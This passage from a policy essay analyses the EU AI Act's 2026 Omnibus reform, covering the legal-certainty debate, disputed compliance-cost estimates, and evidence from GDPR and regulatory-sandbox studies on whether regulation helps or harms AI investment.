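The Commission justified the reform's urgent entry into force by the need "to ensure legal certainty", and the final text repeats the phrase. Opponents also appealed to legal certainty. Nicoletta Rangone, a professor of administrative law, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation* that changing core provisions months before they apply would undermine stability, challenge legitimate expectations and weaken trust in the law. The Commission was largely concerned with the clarity of the rules, because nobody could yet say exactly what compliance required, whereas Rangone was concerned with their stability, which is another part of legal certainty. Virkkunen had warned that delays could undermine certainty, then within a year proposed a delay to ensure it.

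"Legitimate expectations" is a principle of EU law that protects people who have relied on an assurance from the authorities. A legal claim based on it would probably fail here. The Court of Justice has long held that businesses cannot count on the legislature leaving a rule unchanged when it has the power to alter it. The delay also removed a burden, so a company that prepared early would be complaining that its competitors had been spared that burden. Rangone's point is stronger as an economic objection, because a company that has seen one deadline move will be more hesitant to prepare for the next.

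In a hypothetical case, preparing now costs a company €0.2m, and preparing in a rush at the last minute costs €0.3m. If legislators delay the rules again and change them, a company that prepared early must spend another €0.1m to redo the work, while one that waited can prepare at the normal price of €0.2m. Preparing early is cheaper only if the chance of another such delay is below 50%. Above that, even a company that intends to obey the law saves money by waiting. Legislators may then take its inaction as evidence that industry is not ready.

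AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which presents a joint analysis with European Digital Rights, Access Now, Amnesty International and other civil-society groups, warns that changing the rules could also teach powerful companies to treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it. The groups also stress that employers, schools and police forces already use AI, and that the people it affects must wait longer for safeguards such as human oversight.

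Rangone and these groups criticised the lack of an impact assessment, although Caroli accepted that there had been no time for a proper one and no proper data to collect. The Commission had called its amendments technical and written that no options could "meaningfully be tested and compared". That is hard to accept, because negotiators replaced the conditional start with another option within six months. Without an assessment, neither side can say how much investment the delay saved or how much preparation it wasted.

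### What else the reform changed

Besides moving dates, the AI Omnibus made other changes that affect stability, most clearly for AI in machinery. The original Act applied its own high-risk requirements to safety components of machines. The reform moves these components under the Machinery Regulation, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements. As a safety component, the camera that watches a press operator's face will now fall mainly under machinery law, including provisions that the Commission has yet to write. Those provisions must apply by 2 August 2028, but the reform sets no earlier deadline for publishing them. The maker can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, so at least some of its preparation would still be useful.

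The reform also changed a duty that companies had been under since February 2025, to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The Commission proposed replacing it with a duty on governments and itself to encourage training. Legislators settled on a compromise under which companies must support their employees' learning but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The reform also banned AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026, about four months after the reform entered into force. They too were a late addition to a simplification bill, though few people would want a longer wait for them.

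Products already on the market get the most certainty. A high-risk system first sold before the new dates is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly, and the seller can keep supplying new units of the same model. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A recruitment tool launched in the extra 16 months may therefore never have to comply if its maker leaves the design alone. This exemption is valuable to makers, but it gives them a reason to avoid significant design changes in a field where regular updates make products better and safer. It also depends heavily on what counts as a "significant" change.

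Amended law is not necessarily easier to read. A commentary published on the European-law website Jean Monnet Saar described the proposal as very technical changes to a law not yet fully implemented, hard to interpret even for scholars who had studied the field for years. The European Commission had evidence that pointed towards a lighter approach. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the reform, reports that stakeholders repeatedly described simplification as often "less about modifying the rules" and more about clarifying how they apply.

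### The argument since August 2026

Despite the delay, the AI Office gained powers on 2 August 2026 to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and the transparency rules began to apply. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) sets out the official case that the rules give businesses clearer obligations and a practical way to show compliance, and give people and companies more confidence in AI. More than 180 organisations had signed the code of practice on marking AI-generated content. That supports the claim about clarity, since companies are more likely to sign up to instructions they can follow, but it is so far little evidence of public confidence.

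In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 1 September 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo writes that the reform "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain". She considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes to them more cosmetic than real. A start-up that does not know whether it faces one conformity assessment or several may still not know in December 2027. The reform lets one body carry out a combined assessment, but Raposo notes that few bodies are qualified to work under all the laws involved. Existing product assessors may check AI under a transitional permission, but it ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in products begin.

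Raposo's criticism is strongest on these questions of design, which postponement does not resolve. It is weaker on standards, where extra time does help. The first standard gained legal effect six weeks after she wrote. "Cosmetic" is also too harsh for a reform that redefined safety components and moved machinery into another law. AlgorithmWatch and its partners saw the same reform as deregulation. Raposo was asking whether companies' obligations had become clearer and lighter, while the campaigners were asking whether people had lost protection, so a change such as the transfer of machinery could disappoint both.

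More amendments may follow. Alongside the reform, the Commission launched a Digital Fitness Check, a review of the combined effect of EU digital laws, and said the review would identify where "further adjustments" were needed. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* gives the review's planned adoption date as the first quarter of 2027. That is well before the high-risk duties begin, so a company planning for December 2027 has to allow for another possible change. The Commission's evaluation of the AI Act itself is not due until 2029.

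Premise 4 has therefore failed its first test on stability. By asking for the delay, the Commission conceded that the original timetable did not give companies the certainty it had promised in 2021, but not that binding rules cannot provide it. It kept nearly all the requirements for high-risk systems and blamed the missing standards and authorities. Companies will be able to check that explanation in December 2027, if that date holds.

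## Whether trust and certainty outweigh the costs

The European Commission accepted that compliance costs would make AI projects less attractive, but it expected greater uptake to outweigh them. Its *Impact Assessment* (2021) says the effect on uptake was "likely to increase demand even faster", but gives no figure. It does cite a McKinsey forecast that companies quick to adopt AI would gain about 122% in economic value by 2030, while slow ones could lose around 23% of their cash flow. That forecast estimates what AI is worth to a company, not how many more companies would adopt it because of a law.

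The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021), which checks the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the first draft of this one in December 2020. It found that the draft did not show how large the costs were for the systems the law would regulate, or whether fixed costs would keep SMEs out of the market. It also asked how a changing list of high-risk products could be compatible with legal certainty, a good question because a company whose product is off the list today cannot be sure it will stay off. The final assessment presents the changeable list as a protection against fragmentation, because a member state that wants to regulate another use can ask for an addition to the EU list instead of passing its own law. The list therefore makes the rules more uniform across member states but somewhat less stable over time.

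The Board approved a much-revised draft in March 2021, but still complained that it neither justified its cost figures nor gave their sources. A table of benefits attached to the opinion lists both "higher trust and legal certainty" and higher uptake as "not directly quantifiable". According to a note, calculating them is possible in theory, but would take far more data or many assumptions. The table of costs has figures in euros. The Commission had no calculation to support premise 5, that the gain exceeds the cost, although an unquantified benefit can still be large, and some of the Act's benefits, such as less discrimination, are hard to price at all.

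### From rules to trust, and from trust to use

Trust can outweigh the Act's costs only if the law makes people trust AI more and that trust leads them to use it more. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), a study for the UK government, quantifies both effects. One of its two scenarios closely resembles the EU's design, with bans, pre-sale conformity assessments for high-risk systems, transparency duties and voluntary codes.

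The consultants found almost no evidence on how regulation changes trust, so they relied on interviews with companies and experts. They assumed transparency duties would raise trust by half a point on a five-point scale among the customers those duties reach, and bans would raise it by a quarter of a point among everyone. They assumed conformity assessments would add nothing, because most people would never hear of them. If that is right, one of the Act's more burdensome duties would not increase public trust, though it may still improve safety.

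The consultants put the average rise in trust at 0.08 points. Using a study of how perceived risk affects online shopping, they converted this into a 0.38% rise in people's intention to buy AI products. The average looks too low, since the bans alone should add 0.25 points across the whole market. They seem to have averaged the effects of six provisions when they should have added them. But even multiplying the result by six would give a rise in purchase intention of only about 2.3%.

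The consultants' treatment of uncertainty is more awkward for the Commission, because they assumed that a new AI law would create it. They used an index that counts newspaper articles about policy uncertainty, which rose by 0.19 points in the UK in the month the GDPR took effect (the Brexit referendum added 2.57). Other research had linked a one-point rise to a fall of 4.7 percentage points in smaller firms' investment rate. On these figures, a new AI regulator would reduce that rate by about 0.9 percentage points, from a starting level of 13–16%, for two years. The consultants did not model any later gain from clearer law, so their work does not test whether one exists.

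AI revenues fell overall in both of Frontier Economics' scenarios. Bans reduced them the most, and trust was the only positive effect the firm quantified. It called the trust result indicative and left the value of preventing harm out of the total. The study is useful mainly for showing how large the gains from trust would have to be to outweigh the costs.

More recent surveys also suggest that trust and use are only loosely connected. KPMG and the University of Melbourne questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. About 70% thought AI needed regulation and only 46% were willing to trust it, yet 66% used it regularly. So at least a fifth of respondents used AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

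Companies have also taken up AI quickly. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 8% of EU companies with ten or more employees used AI in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. The growth began before the Act entered into force, and generative AI is an obvious explanation for much of it. Other factors clearly matter a lot, because the share in 2025 was 42% in Denmark and about 5% in Romania, although the same Act applies in both. This doesn't rule out an effect of the Act, because nobody knows how fast use would have grown without it.

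A chatbot is a poor guide to high-risk systems, where mistakes are more serious. But for many high-risk systems, the people affected are not the customers. A job applicant does not choose the software that sorts CVs, so the applicant's distrust reduces sales only if it worries the employer. The employer wants to know whether using the tool is lawful, which is a matter of legal certainty. Hacker and colleagues report that the companies they interviewed thought a common European framework strengthened public trust, but this too is what companies believe about the public.

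### The cost dispute

Both sides took their best-known figures from the same research. The *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated how many hours each duty would take an average company and multiplied those hours by an hourly wage. The study put the cost of developing an average AI system at €170,000.

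| Duty | Estimated cost | Treatment in the impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Data | €2,763 | Counted |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Counted |
| Providing information | €3,627 | Counted |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Left out for companies that follow normal good practice |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Treated as a running cost for the user |

The three counted duties come to almost €11,000. The European Commission deducted about a third for work that companies would do anyway, which left €6,000–7,000, or about 4% of the development cost. If an outside body must check the system, the check adds €3,000–7,500. Assuming that 5–15% of AI systems would be high-risk, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost a total of €100–500 million in 2025, plus around €100 million for outside checks.

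Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, estimated a much higher cost. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington. He put the annual cost at €10.9 billion by 2025 and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%.

CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the original study, replied in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that he had misused its data. All five duties together cost 17% of the development price, and Mueller had apparently applied that 17% to all AI investment. The arithmetic bears this out. The higher of the two market forecasts in the impact assessment adds up to €182 billion for 2021–2025, and 17% of that is €31 billion. But most AI carries none of these duties, and few companies would pay for all five from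 scratch. The result changes enormously with the assumptions:

| Share of AI investment that is high-risk | Cost as a share of development | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (Mueller) | 17% | €31 billion |
| 58% (the most that appliedAI's sample allows) | 17% | €18 billion |
| 18% (appliedAI's clear cases) | 17% | €5.6 billion |
| 10% (CEPS) | 17% | €3.1 billion |
| 10% (CEPS) | 4% | €0.7 billion |

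The high-risk share explains more of the gap than anything else. *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (WIRED, 2021) quotes Mueller himself as saying that the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk". The €31 billion estimate is not credible, but no one can be confident of the lowest figure either while companies still struggle to classify their products.

Mueller's claim about small companies was better supported. He said that one with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for a single high-risk product, mostly for a quality-management system, the procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors its products. CEPS had estimated that such a system would cost €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, and suspected that Mueller had added the €330,000 and the €71,400 together. The Commission's figure of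 €6,000–7,000 excludes both costs. According to the WIRED article, Commission staff said that including them would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had such procedures.

That is reasonable for a maker of medical devices, since product law already requires a quality-management system, but much less so for a start-up that sells recruitment software and has never had a product certified. The Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality-management system, although a smaller company's may be simpler. The cheapest new one costs €193,000, which a provider with 20 products could spread to less than €10,000 each. The impact assessment, however, assumed that most SMEs develop only one or two AI applications a year, and it put an average SME's annual value added at €174,000, less than the cost of that system. Its statement that the requirements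 "would not create a barrier to market entry for SMEs" is very hard to accept for such companies.

As a rough example, suppose a recruitment tool costs €170,000 to develop, will earn €200,000 if it is lawful, and costs €6,500 to bring into compliance. Clearer law would make up for the compliance cost if it cut the chance of an adverse ruling by just over three percentage points, which seems achievable. Trust alone would have to raise sales by about 3%, more than eight times the effect in Frontier's model. But if the company also has to spend €193,000 on a new quality-management system, its total costs rise to almost €370,000. It would then make a large loss even if the tool were certain to be lawful, and trust would have to raise sales by about 85% to remove that loss. Premise 5 could therefore hold for an established medical-device company that already has such a system and fail for a start-up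 that doesn't.

### Estimates since 2021

Later critics have often reused the 2021 numbers. Axel Voss (2022) objected that the €32 hourly wage behind them was far too low for AI developers and compliance specialists. His objection was fair, but higher wages would also raise the cost of developing the system, so compliance costs would not grow as much in relative terms. He also wrote that a quality-management system costs "at least €400,000", although Mueller had given that figure as the maximum.

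Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), who heads the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, estimates in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* that a company with 50 workers making an AI tool for a regulated product would pay €320,000–600,000 at first and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. The €320,000 comes from the 2021 study and the €600,000 from a 2025 study by the German AI Association. She reports that the German study found annual operating costs of €300,000, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. These add up to €600,000, so her "initial" cost appears to include a year of operating costs. Her association estimates the total for the EU at €3.3 billion a year, less than a third of Mueller's figure for 2025, although her title gives €31 billion.

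She also describes a manufacturer whose production kept stopping at night because animals set off the safety barriers. It developed an AI camera to tell people from other objects, but abandoned the project after looking at what the AI Act required. The story shows that the prospect of the rules can stop a useful product before they apply. The rules may still have been right, because a camera that decides whether a machine should stop for a person needs careful testing. Bonefeld-Dahl wanted sector law to govern such products, and four months later the AI Omnibus made that change for machinery.

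Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a newer Commission estimate of €23,850–40,400 per system for products already under safety and quality-management rules. Mills does not name its source document, so the estimate calls for some caution. If it is correct, the cost is roughly four to six times the 2021 figure, even for the companies the Commission considered best prepared.

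Writing for ITIF, Nagrath (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that American companies will bear a disproportionate share of the Act's costs because they supply most of Europe's general-purpose models and many of its high-risk systems. She gives no total. However, the Commission's own analysis assumed that developers eventually pass the costs on to users, so European customers would pay too.

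### Evidence from the GDPR and a financial sandbox

Nobody can yet measure how the high-risk duties affect investment, because the first of them do not apply until December 2027. The nearest comparison is the GDPR, which the Commission also defended as a way to promote innovation, according to *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026).

The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture funding for technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. In an early version of their study, the number of EU deals fell by about 18% relative to American ones, and the average amount raised per deal fell by about 40%. The declines were largest for young companies. This is decent evidence that a broad new law can deter investors at first, but the study covers only a short period. Investors also have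 less reason to react suddenly to the AI Act, since its duties take effect in stages and the heaviest apply to a minority of products.

Rebecca Janßen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Those percentages do not apply to the AI Act, because nearly any app may handle personal data and few apps are high-risk AI. But the AI Act may well affect developers in the same way. A fixed cost deters developers who don't yet know whether their product will succeed, and some of the products they give up would have become popular.

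Mert Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European companies with similar American ones. After the GDPR, the European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing, which the economists estimated was equivalent to a 20% rise in the cost of data. This is the weakest of the three comparisons because the GDPR directly restricts the collection and use of personal data, while the AI Act mostly requires companies to test, document and supervise their systems. AI companies would also still bear the GDPR's costs if the EU repealed the AI Act.

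None of the three studies estimates the value of better privacy, so they cannot show whether the GDPR was worthwhile. They are, however, evidence against the expectation that a single European law would quickly attract investment by creating trust.

The best evidence in the Commission's favour comes from finance. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that new companies that entered the UK financial regulator's sandbox raised about 15% more capital over the following two years than comparable companies outside it. Their chance of raising any capital rose by half. The European Commission cited the 15% figure when it argued for sandboxes under the AI Act.

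The finding supports premise 1, since the economists attributed part of the gain to lower regulatory costs or uncertainty. But they also thought that the sandbox gave investors better information about the companies. A regulator's decision to admit a company may also impress investors, though this advantage would shrink if every applicant got in. The study measures the effect of individual guidance under existing financial law, so it is a good argument for well-staffed sandboxes but provides little evidence on whether the high-risk duties themselves attract capital.

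### Other causes of Europe's lag

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that critics blame regulation for problems with other causes. European start-ups find it harder to raise capital, bankruptcy laws punish failure harshly, and the market remains divided by language and national law. The United States has also been much better at attracting foreign talent. American technology companies were already far ahead before the EU adopted its stricter digital laws, so those laws cannot explain how the gap began.

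Meyers and de Streel, writing for the Brussels think tank CERRE, give an example that supports her. The Commission hoped the GDPR would create a European industry in privacy-enhancing technology, but the United States now leads that field. Meyers and de Streel attribute this largely to the availability of high-risk capital and to American labour law, which makes it cheaper for a company to dismiss staff if a large, risky investment fails.

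Bradford's explanation of Europe's past weakness is persuasive. It shows that weakening the AI Act would not give Europe an American-style capital market, but a law that is only a minor cause of Europe's weakness can still have costs that exceed its benefits. Her point about fragmentation supports premise 3, although a single AI law leaves most other divisions in the European market in place.

The CERRE review, which received support or input from Amazon, Microsoft and several regulators, among others, argues that regulation can help innovation when it corrects a specific market failure, companies have a realistic alternative to what they do now, and the rules are strict enough to change behaviour without driving companies away. It rejects the claims that regulation is bad for innovation and that it reliably produces it. Most of the supporting evidence comes from environmental law. Carbon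 pricing, for example, encouraged investment in clean technology partly because companies could see alternatives such as renewable energy. The review found very little research on whether digital regulation works the same way, and growing evidence that the costs of much of it exceed the opportunities it creates.

There is a reasonable case that the AI Act addresses a market failure. An employer cannot easily see whether a recruitment tool discriminates, so an honest developer may struggle to prove that its product is better than a careless rival's. A better alternative is also available, because developers can test for bias and correct it. It is harder to judge whether the Act is too strict. In studies of environmental regulation, tougher rules often increase innovation up to a point and reduce it beyond that. Whether the Act goes past that point depends on how much testing and documentation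 the harmonised standards require, and most of those standards do not yet exist.
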